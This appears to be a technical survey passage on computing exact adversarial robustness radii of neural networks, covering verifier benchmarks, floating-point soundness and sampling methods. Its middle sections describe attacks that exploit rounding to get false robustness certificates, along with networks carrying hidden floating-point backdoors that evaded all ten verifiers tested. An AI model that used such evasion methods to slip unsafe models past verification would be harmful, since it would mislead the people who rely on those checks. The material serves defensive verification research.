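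### Reusing facts from larger distances

The queries in a bisection differ only in ε, yet verifiers normally start each one from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues avoid some of the repeated work by recording conflicts, which are combinations of unit states that the verifier has ruled out. A conflict means that no input within the current distance both produces those states and changes the class.

A conflict found at one distance remains valid at every smaller distance, because the smaller region contains no new inputs. It may not hold at a larger distance. In the one-input network, a query at distance 2 shows that the class cannot change while ReLU(x − 1) is on. This remains true at 1.5 but not at 3, where x = 3.5 is a counterexample with that unit on. Bisection both raises and lowers the distance, so each query can reuse conflicts only from earlier queries at larger distances, including any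 that timed out.

Elsaleh and colleagues pass the conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that solves true-or-false constraints. If one conflict rules out units A and B both being on, and another rules out A being on while B is off, the solver derives that A must be off, and the verifier can use this to tighten its bounds. If the conflicts rule out every continuation of a case, the verifier discards that case.

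They added this method to Marabou and tried to find the l-infinity radii of 1,000 MNIST images to a precision of 0.001. The network was fully connected, with two layers of 256 units.

| Method | Radii settled | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Each query from scratch | 160 | 315.6 s |
| Reusing conflicts | 185 | 233.5 s |

Reusing conflicts cut the mean time by 26%. The verifier recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image, but inherited conflicts eliminated a case or fixed a unit's state only about eight times per image. Elsaleh and colleagues did not shorten the conflicts to the necessary states, which would have made them apply to more cases.

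Even with reuse, the search left 815 of the 1,000 radii unsettled, on a network that is tiny by current standards. It still produced valid bounds for those images, but they were more than 0.001 apart. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so a user who needed less precision could expect the search to settle more radii. A faster verifier than Marabou, which did not compete in VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026, might also settle more. But the experiment is clear evidence that exact radii can take a lot of computation even for a network with a few hundred units.

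### Radii across a test set

Researchers often summarize robustness by the share of test inputs for which a model classifies every point within a fixed distance correctly. But two networks that are both robust on 90% of images at a distance of 0.02 might differ widely at 0.03, with one robust on 85% and the other on only 10%. Bosman and colleagues therefore study the distribution of radii over a set of inputs, which they call a robustness distribution.

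They computed these distributions for 12 fully connected MNIST networks common in verification research, using correctly classified images. For 11 of the networks, a statistical test supported a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. It has a long tail of images with unusually large radii. For example, if the median is 0.02 and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 2, about two thirds of the radii lie between 0.01 and 0.04, but about 2% exceed 0.08. Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 that the radii of correctly classified inputs often follow a normal distribution, so the shape may depend on the network and the method used to compute the radii.

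Bosman and colleagues suggest that knowing the distribution of radii would let researchers make assumptions about inputs whose radii the verifier could not find, but those inputs may not be typical. More units can switch at larger distances, so queries for images with large radii are probably more likely to time out. A curve fitted only to the radii the verifier found could then underestimate the share of images with large radii.

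The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. An image that needed a large perturbation on one network usually needed a large one on the others too, although this correlation was weaker for test images. But some images were easy to perturb on one network and much harder on another. The adversarial examples for the same image also differed between networks and often belonged to different classes.

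Adversarial training, which includes perturbed examples in the training data, significantly increased the radii in most cases. It generally increased the computation needed for verification, and most of the resulting distributions of radii were not log-normal. For some networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to produce dependable distributions.

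Liu and colleagues found in 2020 that adversarial examples have much smaller radii than correctly classified inputs, especially when they come from strong attacks. This is expected when an attack looks for the smallest perturbation, because the resulting example lies just beyond the decision boundary. An attacker who made a larger change could move further past the boundary and obtain an adversarial example with a larger radius.

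### What verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP runs verifiers on shared benchmarks, with time limits and rented computers of equal cost. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2025 benchmarks. A query counts as solved if the verifier finds a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Queries | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | Fully connected, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
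| CORA (small images) | Fully connected, 7 layers of 250 units | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 22 | 131 | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet | Residual | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| ViT (CIFAR-10) | Vision transformers, 2 or 3 layers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | Convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |

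The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. VGG16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but its benchmark has only 18 queries. Some of those allow only one pixel to change, whereas a transformer query allows every colour value to change by up to 1/255.

For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the benchmark organizers removed images that a basic form of bound propagation could already verify. For the transformers, they also removed images on which a strong attack succeeded. The shares of solved queries in the table therefore understate how well α,β-CROWN would do on randomly chosen images. On CIFAR-100, another verifier, NNV, reported 190 proofs, but at least 19 of them conflict with counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found.

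The time needed also depends on how a network represents its function. The ReluSplitter benchmark contains both original networks and versions rewritten so that units that were always on or always off can switch. A rewritten network computes the same function as the original, so it has the same radius at every input, but it is harder to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the full benchmark in 2025.

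α,β-CROWN also came first in July 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The largest network was still VGG16, and the image-classifying transformers were the same two small ones, with accuracies of about 60% on CIFAR-10. One entrant, SuperSimple, only ran an attack followed by bound propagation, with no splitting. It came ninth of 13 tools and serves as a baseline for how much the more elaborate searches add.

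A benchmark proposed for 2026 draws on a test of six convolutional networks, all with certified training. For each network, the test ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images at one fixed distance, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) timed out. The table shows the two networks with the most timeouts, both tested on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity distance of 2/255.

| Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
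|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The narrower network has higher certified accuracy, but this does not show that it is more robust. If every timed-out image were robust, the share of robust images would be 72.62% for the narrower network and 74.61% for the wide one.

### Why a single distance is easier

A query at a fixed distance is easy if the exact radius is much larger or much smaller than that distance. In the one-input network, the smallest margin within distance 1 is 1. Linear bounds without splitting give 0.75, which is loose but still positive, so it proves robustness. Within distance 2.49, the smallest margin is 0.01, and the same method gives about −0.59, which is too loose for a proof. A proof this close to the radius needs almost exact bounds, which usually require many more splits in a large network.

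Counterexamples are also harder to find just beyond the radius. Within distance 2.51 of x = 0.5, only inputs between 3 and 3.01 change the class. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, such a region can be a tiny fraction of the ball, and an attack may miss it. The verifier then has to find it by branching.

A benchmark that tests every image at the same distance contains some of these borderline cases, but most images have a radius further from that distance. Bisection creates borderline cases for every image. To find a radius to within 0.001, the verifier must prove robustness at one distance and find a counterexample at another at most 0.001 larger, so at least one of the two distances is within 0.0005 of the exact radius.

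This helps explain why α,β-CROWN solved 95% of fixed-distance queries in the 2026 test while Marabou determined 18.5% of radii on a much simpler network. The two experiments used different verifiers, training methods and time limits, so they do not measure how much of the difference arises because finding a radius is harder than checking one distance. Users who only need to know whether an input is safe up to a particular distance can avoid most of this computation by checking that distance alone.

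## Numerical errors in exact radii

The methods so far treat inputs, weights and scores as real numbers. Computers usually store them in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of most operations. This rounding can make an "exact" radius wrong in two ways. The solver rounds while it computes the radius. The network also rounds when it runs, so the program that classifies images differs slightly from the function that the verifier analysed.

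The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is therefore 0 in 32 bits but 1 in 64 bits. The result can also depend on the order of operations. In 64 bits, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. A network's scores come from long sums, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

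### Solver tolerances

Integer-program solvers usually work in floating point and accept solutions that violate a constraint by less than a small tolerance. The earlier one-input network has margin m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) and a radius of 2.5 at x = 0.5. With a tolerance of 10^(−6), a solver may accept a margin of 10^(−6) as a tie and report a radius of 2.499999, a harmless error.

Multiplying all the network's scores by 10^(−6) leaves the predictions and the radius unchanged but reduces the margin at x = 0 to 10^(−6). The solver may accept this point as a tie and report a radius of 0.5.

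The on/off variables also have a tolerance. If the solver treats a = 10^(−6) as zero, the constraint y ≤ u·a lets a unit with upper bound u = 10^6 output 1 even though it counts as off. Tight bounds on the units therefore improve accuracy as well as speed.

Both errors allow invalid solutions, so they make the computed radius too small or produce false counterexamples. A false proof is more dangerous because it makes the computed radius too large. This can happen when rounding leads the solver to discard a case that contains a real adversarial example.

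Rounding can make the computed radius too large even for linear classifiers, which have an exact formula. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) moved inputs towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values. They found adversarial examples within the computed radius for over 50% of inputs on random linear classifiers and up to 23% on a linear support vector machine for MNIST. These figures use the computed size of the perturbation, which is itself rounded. The rates were lower, but still above zero, when a guaranteed upper bound on the true size had to fall within the radius.

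### Adversarial examples inside verified distances

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to show that rounding leads complete verifiers to approve unsafe inputs. They attacked MIPVerify, the integer-program verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built, on small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The l-infinity distances were 0.1 and 2/255. The attack has three steps:

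1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove it robust, so that its exact radius is almost equal to the verified distance.
2. Use the verifier to find the perturbed image with nearly the smallest margin within that distance.
3. Make tiny random changes to this image, of up to 2 × 10^(−7) per pixel, and keep those that reduce the margin when the network actually runs.

They tested 32 images per dataset on five implementations of the same convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. Of the 82 successes, 32 were on Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors.

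The attack selects images at the edge of what the verifier can prove, so its success rate does not apply to ordinary images. But a search for the exact radius ends at this edge for every image.

Loose bounds give some protection against numerical errors. CROWN, the bound-propagation method that α,β-CROWN extends, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still make it wrongly certify robustness by designing a network for the purpose.

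Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether Lipschitz certificates are loose enough to absorb a network's rounding errors. The certifier he attacked is formally proven correct and computes with exact fractions, so rounding occurs only in the network. He found false certificates on all three networks he tried, though only at tiny l2 radii.

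| Number format | Radii of the false certificates found |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 4 × 10^(−4) to 9 × 10^(−3) |
| 32-bit | about 4 × 10^(−8) to 2 × 10^(−6) |
| 64-bit | about 10^(−16) to 5 × 10^(−15) |

A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates in 32-bit arithmetic at the radii normally used for these networks, such as 0.3 for MNIST.

Murray then altered the weights by adding a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. The two changes almost cancel in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating point the large numbers leave rounding errors, just as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 instead of 1. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of them. On CIFAR-10, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

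### Networks that behave differently on different computers

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the mathematical network, from practical soundness, which concerns the program that runs. They built networks with hidden backdoors to show how much the two can differ.

One backdoor uses the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 to detect the number format. The network classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another backdoor detects the order of addition. On the same graphics processor and software, the network with this backdoor had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

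The hardest backdoor to detect adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number, then subtracts it. In this order the result is 512. If the large number is added first, rounding removes every 1 and the result is 0, which triggers the backdoor.

Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, including DeepPoly, MIPVerify and several versions of β-CROWN. All ten missed both this backdoor and the one that detects the number format. None of the eight computing environments they tried triggered the hardest backdoor, but the researchers argue that a verifier should cover every order of operations that could occur.

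These networks are malicious by design, so the result matters most to anyone verifying a network from an untrusted supplier. Murray's tests on normally trained networks are a better guide to accidental errors.

### Test cases with known answers

Verifier errors are hard to detect because the correct answer is usually unknown. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one, but it can penalize a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. Troxell and colleagues therefore built 225 instances that are robust by construction.

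One construction uses pairs of units with inputs z and 2γ − z, where γ is positive. The two inputs add up to 2γ, so the larger is always at least γ. The network takes the larger output from each pair and uses the smallest of these values as the predicted class's score. This score is therefore at least γ, while every other class scores zero. A verifier that bounds each unit separately may allow both outputs in a pair to be zero, so it needs more computation to find a proof.

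Another 31 instances use exact radii from an integer program. The networks have 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 units. The test distances range from half the exact radius to more than 0.999 of it. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers with a limit of 600 seconds per instance.

| Verifier | Correct on the 31 exact-radius instances | Correct on all 225 | False counterexamples | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
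|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 19 | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 19 | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 19 | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 24 | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Several verifiers reported false counterexamples at 0.999 of the exact radius, and Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances. However, verifiers more often failed by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each failed to settle 12 of the exact-radius instances but reported no false counterexamples.

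Some labels are less certain than others. If the integer-program solver works in floating point, as most do, its tolerance could affect the labels at distances closest to the radius. For another 22 instances, which use polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues checked robustness with a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which is not a proof.

Troxell and colleagues also tested distances slightly above the exact radius, where a counterexample exists, and found a bug in one verifier, which they do not name. Its integer-program step checked the rival classes one by one but returned only the last result. If an earlier class was reachable and the last was not, the verifier reported a proof of robustness. Just above the exact radius, often only one rival is reachable, so these instances are well suited to finding such a bug. The developers have since fixed the step so that it reports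 a counterexample as soon as any rival is reachable, and a proof only after ruling out all of them.

### Exact arithmetic and outward rounding

A solver can avoid rounding by storing every number as a ratio of two whole numbers, but these whole numbers can become very long. Murray reports that, for one CIFAR-10 network, bounding how much each layer can stretch a vector took tens of hours with exact fractions. His method, which uses 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error, took 19.5 seconds and gave almost identical bounds.

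Jia and Rinard also point out that every step that prepares the integer program would have to be exact. Even then, the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and they had not found a deep learning library that offers exact arithmetic.

Outward rounding is faster. The program stores an interval for each value, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. With three decimal digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. For a linear classifier, the program gets a safe radius by dividing a lower bound on the score's absolute value by an upper bound on the dual norm and rounding the result down. Jin and colleagues recommend this approach.

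The intervals must account for the deployed network's precision and order of operations if they are to cover that network too. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is sound if it follows the network's fixed order, but it can miss possible results if the order varies. Software can enforce a fixed order, though *TAO* (2025) notes that this slows computation and takes engineering effort.

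Murray's certifier handles the network's rounding separately, by requiring the margin to exceed the usual Lipschitz limit plus a proved bound on the rounding error anywhere within the certified distance. The table shows the share of test images it certified in 32 bits. The last column gives the share when a 64-bit run of the network is used to tighten the rounding bound.

| Dataset | l2 radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | Including it | With 64-bit measurements |
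|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| EMNIST (62 kinds of character) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |

Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the task, since CIFAR-10 inputs are very large compared with the certified distance. Network size alone does not explain the loss, because the EMNIST and CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture. With 64-bit arithmetic there was no loss on any dataset, while with 16-bit arithmetic the method certified nothing.

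Another option is to change the network so that rounding errors cannot accumulate. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. Every exact sum is then a multiple of the product of the two steps, so rounding to the nearest such multiple removes any error smaller than half that product. But the modified network's accuracy and radii may differ from the original's.

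### Proofs that another program can check

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), a proof that no counterexample exists is a tree of case splits with a list of multipliers for each final case. Multiplying the constraints by these multipliers and adding the results gives a contradiction.

For example, suppose a verifier has to prove that the one-input network is robust within distance 2 of x = 0.5, so x is at most 2.5. The verifier splits on the unit ReLU(x − 1).

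- If the unit is on, the margin is 3 − x, so a change of class requires x ≥ 3. Adding −x ≤ −3 to x ≤ 2.5 gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible.
- If the unit is off, the margin is 1 + y, where y = ReLU(x) is at least zero. A change of class requires 1 + y ≤ 0. Adding −y ≤ 0 gives 1 ≤ 0, which is also impossible.

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are correct. A fast floating-point solver can find the multipliers, and a small program can check them with exact fractions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking one list of multipliers takes time proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. But a hard query can produce very many cases, each needing its own list.

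The checker must be reliable too. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating point itself, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a formally verified checker for Marabou's proofs, the first for neural networks. In related work on logic solvers, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports errors in three proof checkers and five solvers that could lead them to accept false claims.

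A checked proof removes the need to trust the solver, but it still describes the network in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead treats the network as a C program, including its rounding. Murray notes that the networks in the paper's benchmark have at most 170,000 parameters and that the verifiers solved few of the instances.

### Reporting the radius as an interval

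Re-running every reported counterexample on the deployed model catches false ones with little computation. Kaulen and colleagues did this for VNN-COMP 2025 with a standard program for running networks, ignoring the outputs that the verifiers had reported. The test should use the same hardware, number format and batch size as the deployed model. A confirmed counterexample gives an upper bound on that model's radius, but re-running counterexamples cannot detect a false proof of robustness.

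Subtracting a fixed amount from a computed radius does not give a reliable lower bound, because the effect of a rounding error depends on how steep the margin is. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a distance of 0.1 and reporting 0.09999 guarantees nothing, and Jin and colleagues found cases where an attack succeeded even after they subtracted 0.1 from the computed radius.

Suppose rounding can change the one-input network's margin by at most 0.001. The margin falls at rate 1 near the boundary at x = 3, so the error can move the boundary by at most about 0.001. The network's radius therefore lies between about 2.499 and 2.501. If the margin fell at a rate of only 0.001, the same error could move the boundary by 1.

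The safety margin should therefore apply to the scores. If the verifier proves that the margin stays above 0.001 throughout a region, rounding cannot change the class there. The largest distance for which the verifier can prove this is a lower bound on the running network's radius, if the proof also accounts for the verifier's own rounding. The report should give this bound alongside the closest confirmed counterexample, and state which number formats and orders of operations the error bound covers.

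## Attacks and random sampling compared with exact radii

Researchers cannot compute the exact radius for most networks in practical use, so they report one of three very different estimates. An optimizing attack finds an adversarial example, and its distance from the input is an upper bound on the radius. Testing with random noise gives a distance at which the prediction rarely changes, which can be many times the radius. The third estimate is the margin divided by the largest nearby gradient, which is itself estimated from random samples, so the result can be too small or too large.

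### How far attacks overshoot

Marro and Lombardi compared attack distances with exact l-infinity radii on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They used three architectures per dataset and trained each in three ways: normally, on adversarial examples, and on adversarial examples with extra measures that make verification easier. They computed the exact radii for about 2,250 test images per dataset with the integer-program verifier MIPVerify.

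Some attacks, such as projected gradient descent, search within a distance that the user sets, so they do not minimize the perturbation. Marro and Lombardi ran these attacks at a series of shrinking distances and then used bisection. For each image, they kept the closest adversarial example that any of seven methods found. The table shows how much the average distance to these examples exceeded the average exact radius.

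| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest example from all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 508.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform random noise | 414.5% | 1,206.8% |

No single attack came close to the combined result on both datasets. Results also depended heavily on the settings. With 5,000 very small steps, the Brendel–Bethge attack overshot by 509% on CIFAR-10, but with 200 larger steps it overshot by 51%. It still helped on MNIST, where leaving it out raised the combined excess from 4.1% to 6.8%.

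The combined distance was within 1/255 of the exact radius, one brightness step in an ordinary image file, for 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. It was least accurate on an adversarially trained MNIST network, where it exceeded the exact radius by 8.8% on average and was within 1/255 for only 49% of images.

These figures exclude images for which the solver had not proved an optimum. On average, these were 12% of the images for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, though for one CIFAR-10 network they were 44%. They are probably harder than average for the solver, but it is unclear whether they are also harder for attacks.

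The attack distances and exact radii were also almost linearly related. A straight line fitted to them had an average R² of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack that always overshot the exact radius by 10% would be as good as an exact method for many purposes, because one could correct for the excess.

They also fitted lines that the exact radius should fall below for only 1% of images. On held-out images, the share was close to 1% in almost every configuration, though it reached 4% in one. Such a line converts an attack distance into a value that is probably safe for another image from the same dataset on the same network, but it does not certify any particular image. Fitting it also requires exact radii, which can be computed only for sufficiently small networks.

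The main advantage of attacks is speed. A faster set of attack settings took about 8 hours on one desktop computer and gave almost the same accuracy, with average excesses of 4.65% and 2.04%. The full experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

Marro and Lombardi mention one similar earlier test by Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill (2017), which checked the Carlini–Wagner attack on 90 MNIST images and a network with about 20,000 parameters. Neither test shows that the distances found by attacks stay close to the exact radius on networks that are too large for exact search or that have defences that disrupt attacks.

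Attacks can also screen inputs while a model is in use. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an attack on every input and flags the input if the attack finds a different class within distance ε. Suppose someone has moved an image x by at most ε to a point x′ with a different class. Then x is an adversarial example for x′ at the same distance, so an exact attack on x′ will succeed and Counter-Attack will flag x′. If the attack is a heuristic, every flagged input still has a real adversarial example within ε, but some unsafe inputs may pass.

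### Why random noise misses the boundary

Random noise was by far the worst method in the table, and a linear classifier shows why. Suppose a two-class linear model has 784 inputs, as for an MNIST image, and an exact l2 radius of 1. Only the part of a perturbation along the weight vector changes the score. An attack can put the entire perturbation in that direction, but a random perturbation of length s spreads over all 784 dimensions, so the part along the weight vector is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s/√784 = s/28.

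For a random perturbation of length 5, the component toward the boundary has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the boundary is 5.6 standard deviations away. The chance of crossing it is about Φ(−5.6), or about 1 in 100 million, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 random perturbations of this length, the chance of seeing at least one change of class is about 1 in 10,000, although the length is five times the exact radius.

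The next table shows how long random perturbations must be before a given share of them change the class.

| Share that change the class | Length needed (exact radius = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7.5 |
| 0.1% | 9.1 |
| 1% | 12.0 |
| 10% | 21.8 |

These lengths grow with the square root of the number of inputs. For a share of 0.1%, the length is about 18 times the radius for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 126 times for an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528. Drawing points from the whole ball instead of its surface hardly changes this, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near the surface. In 784 dimensions, only about 1 point in 2,600 lies more than 1% of the ball's radius below the surface.

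The same effect occurs in l-infinity. In Marro and Lombardi's experiment, the noise distances were about 5 times the exact radius on MNIST and 13 times on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10's larger number of inputs probably contributed to the difference, but the networks also differed.

A nonlinear boundary can make the gap much larger. Suppose the only inputs near x that the classifier assigns to another class form a ball of radius 0.5 whose centre is 1.5 away from x. The exact radius is then 1. In 784 dimensions, this region takes up 10^(−784) of the volume of the ball of radius 5 around x, so random sampling would almost certainly miss it. An attack might find it if the margin decreases towards the region.

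### What clean samples prove

Random sampling can bound the share of perturbations that change the class, but it doesn't identify the closest one. If this share is p, the chance that N independent samples all keep the class is (1 − p)^N, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/N. So if none of the N samples changes the class, the share is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence.

If 10,000 random perturbations all leave the class unchanged, this shows that at most about 0.03% of perturbations change it. Smaller samples show much less. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProCerDCL* that if 1% of perturbations change the class, a random sample of 100 will miss all of them 37% of the time. About 300 are needed to reduce that chance to 5%.

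The method needs only the network's predictions, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, so it is practical for models that no exact method can handle. The guarantee applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. A result for uniform noise may not hold for another kind of noise, let alone for an attacker who chooses the perturbation.

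*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a yes-or-no test called PROVERO. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns "yes" if the share of failing perturbations is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η. Either answer is acceptable if the share falls in between.

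With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, estimating the share directly requires more than 55 million samples by the standard formula. PROVERO first tests easier questions, such as whether the share is close to zero or above θ, and tests finer distinctions only if necessary. On MNIST networks, it used between 27 and 687 times fewer samples than direct estimation, depending on the settings. It also gave answers for ImageNet networks on which ERAN, a conventional verifier, timed out.

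Checking exactly whether the share of misclassified points is below a threshold is no easier than checking whether a single one exists. In *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) call a network ε-robust within a given distance of an input if the share of misclassified points there is less than ε. They prove that deciding this exactly is PP-complete. The complexity class PP contains all of NP, and one of its standard problems is to decide whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a logical formula. Sampling avoids this difficulty by accepting a small chance of error.

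Huang and colleagues argue that the exact radius is too strict for many practical purposes. A raindrop on a camera can move an image well beyond its radius without causing a mistake, because few of the possible changes at that distance are harmful. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, with l-infinity distances on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, ERAN could usually prove robustness only below 2, but 70% of the regions tested were 0.001-robust at 18.49.

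Some misclassified images were surrounded mostly by inputs that the network classified correctly. For one network, 4.18% of misclassified test images were 0.01-robust with respect to the true label at a distance of 52.86, so for these images, adding random noise of that size led the network to give the correct label more than 99% of the time.

However, the paper's statistical test is weaker than intended. Huang and colleagues set its error probabilities to 0.1%, but their formula mistakenly uses p(1 − p) instead of √(p(1 − p)) as the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome. For ε = 0.001, the printed formula gives 8,991 samples and allows up to 8 failures. A region in which exactly 0.1% of points fail would therefore pass about 46% of the time. A region with 0.2% failures would pass less than 1% of the time, so the error probably doesn't change the broad result.

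Uniform noise does not resemble the effect of a raindrop, so a low failure rate under such noise may reveal little about how the model handles rain. A low failure rate is useful evidence about accidental changes only if the sampled perturbations resemble those that occur in use.

### Searching for a radius by sampling

Repeating such a test at different distances gives a sampled radius, the largest tested distance at which the share of failures stays below the threshold. Baluta and colleagues call this "adversarial hardness" and use a threshold of 0.1%. Across 38 networks, with 25 images for each, its average correlation with attack distance was 0.858 for projected gradient descent and 0.844 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

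Two distances can be highly correlated and still differ greatly in size. For the linear classifier above, the sampled radius at a threshold of 0.1% is always about 9 times the exact radius, so the two would correlate perfectly. Baluta and colleagues caution that adversarial hardness is not the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Their comparison also used attack distances instead of exact radii.

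The correlation with attack distances is not always high. Li and colleagues found an average of about 0.55 when they ran radius searches with a threshold of 1% on 24 combinations of image classifier and dataset. The correlation was close to zero for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, whereas Baluta and colleagues had found 0.79 for a ResNet-50 with projected gradient descent. The two studies used different attacks, thresholds and ways of choosing images, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

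Sampled radii in the new study were usually several times larger than attack distances. In linear fits for networks converted to 8-bit arithmetic, the sampled radius rose by 3.8 to 6.5 for every unit of attack distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to sampling in random directions, most of which are much less harmful than the one an attack finds.

Another test supports this explanation. When only nine pixels in the corner of an MNIST image could change, the median ratio of sampled radius to attack distance was about 0.9. With so few dimensions, random noise has a reasonable chance of pointing toward an adversarial example. On more than half of the images, the sampled radius was smaller than the attack distance. The sampling search stops only when it finds failures slightly beyond the sampled radius, so the attack had probably missed closer adversarial examples on many of these images.

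A radius search also carries a higher risk of error than a single test, because it combines the results of many tests. Li and colleagues start at a distance of 0.1, double it until the test no longer returns "yes", and then use bisection. Each test is wrong with probability at most 1%, but a search can take up to 22 to 32 tests, depending on the setting, so the guaranteed confidence in the whole result is only 68% to 78%. Dividing the permitted error among the tests restores 99% confidence, requires about 1.5 times as many samples, and changes the radius by less than 1%.

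Checking the results after every sample creates a similar problem, because an ordinary confidence interval is valid for only one check. Li and colleagues use intervals that remain valid under repeated checks. Their test can also return "none" when the evidence is insufficient. In four settings, it averaged 83,000 to 130,000 samples per search, compared with 349,000 to 509,000 for PROVERO.

Bisection relies on the share of failures rising with distance, which Huang and colleagues also assume without proof. Li and colleagues give a counterexample in which the input is 0 on a number line and the class changes only between 1 and 2 units away on either side. Half of all points within distance 2 fail, but only 5% of those within distance 20 do. With a threshold of 10%, distance 20 would pass and distance 2 would not. Li and colleagues therefore report only the largest distance that passed, without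 claiming that all smaller distances would pass.

### Estimating the steepest gradient

Hein and Andriushchenko's certified lower bound requires the largest gradient within some distance R of the input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced CLEVER, which estimates it from samples. For one rival class, the method works as follows:

1. Choose 1,024 random points within distance R of the input.
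2. Compute the gradient of the margin at each point and keep the largest dual norm.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value, which serves as the estimate of the largest gradient.
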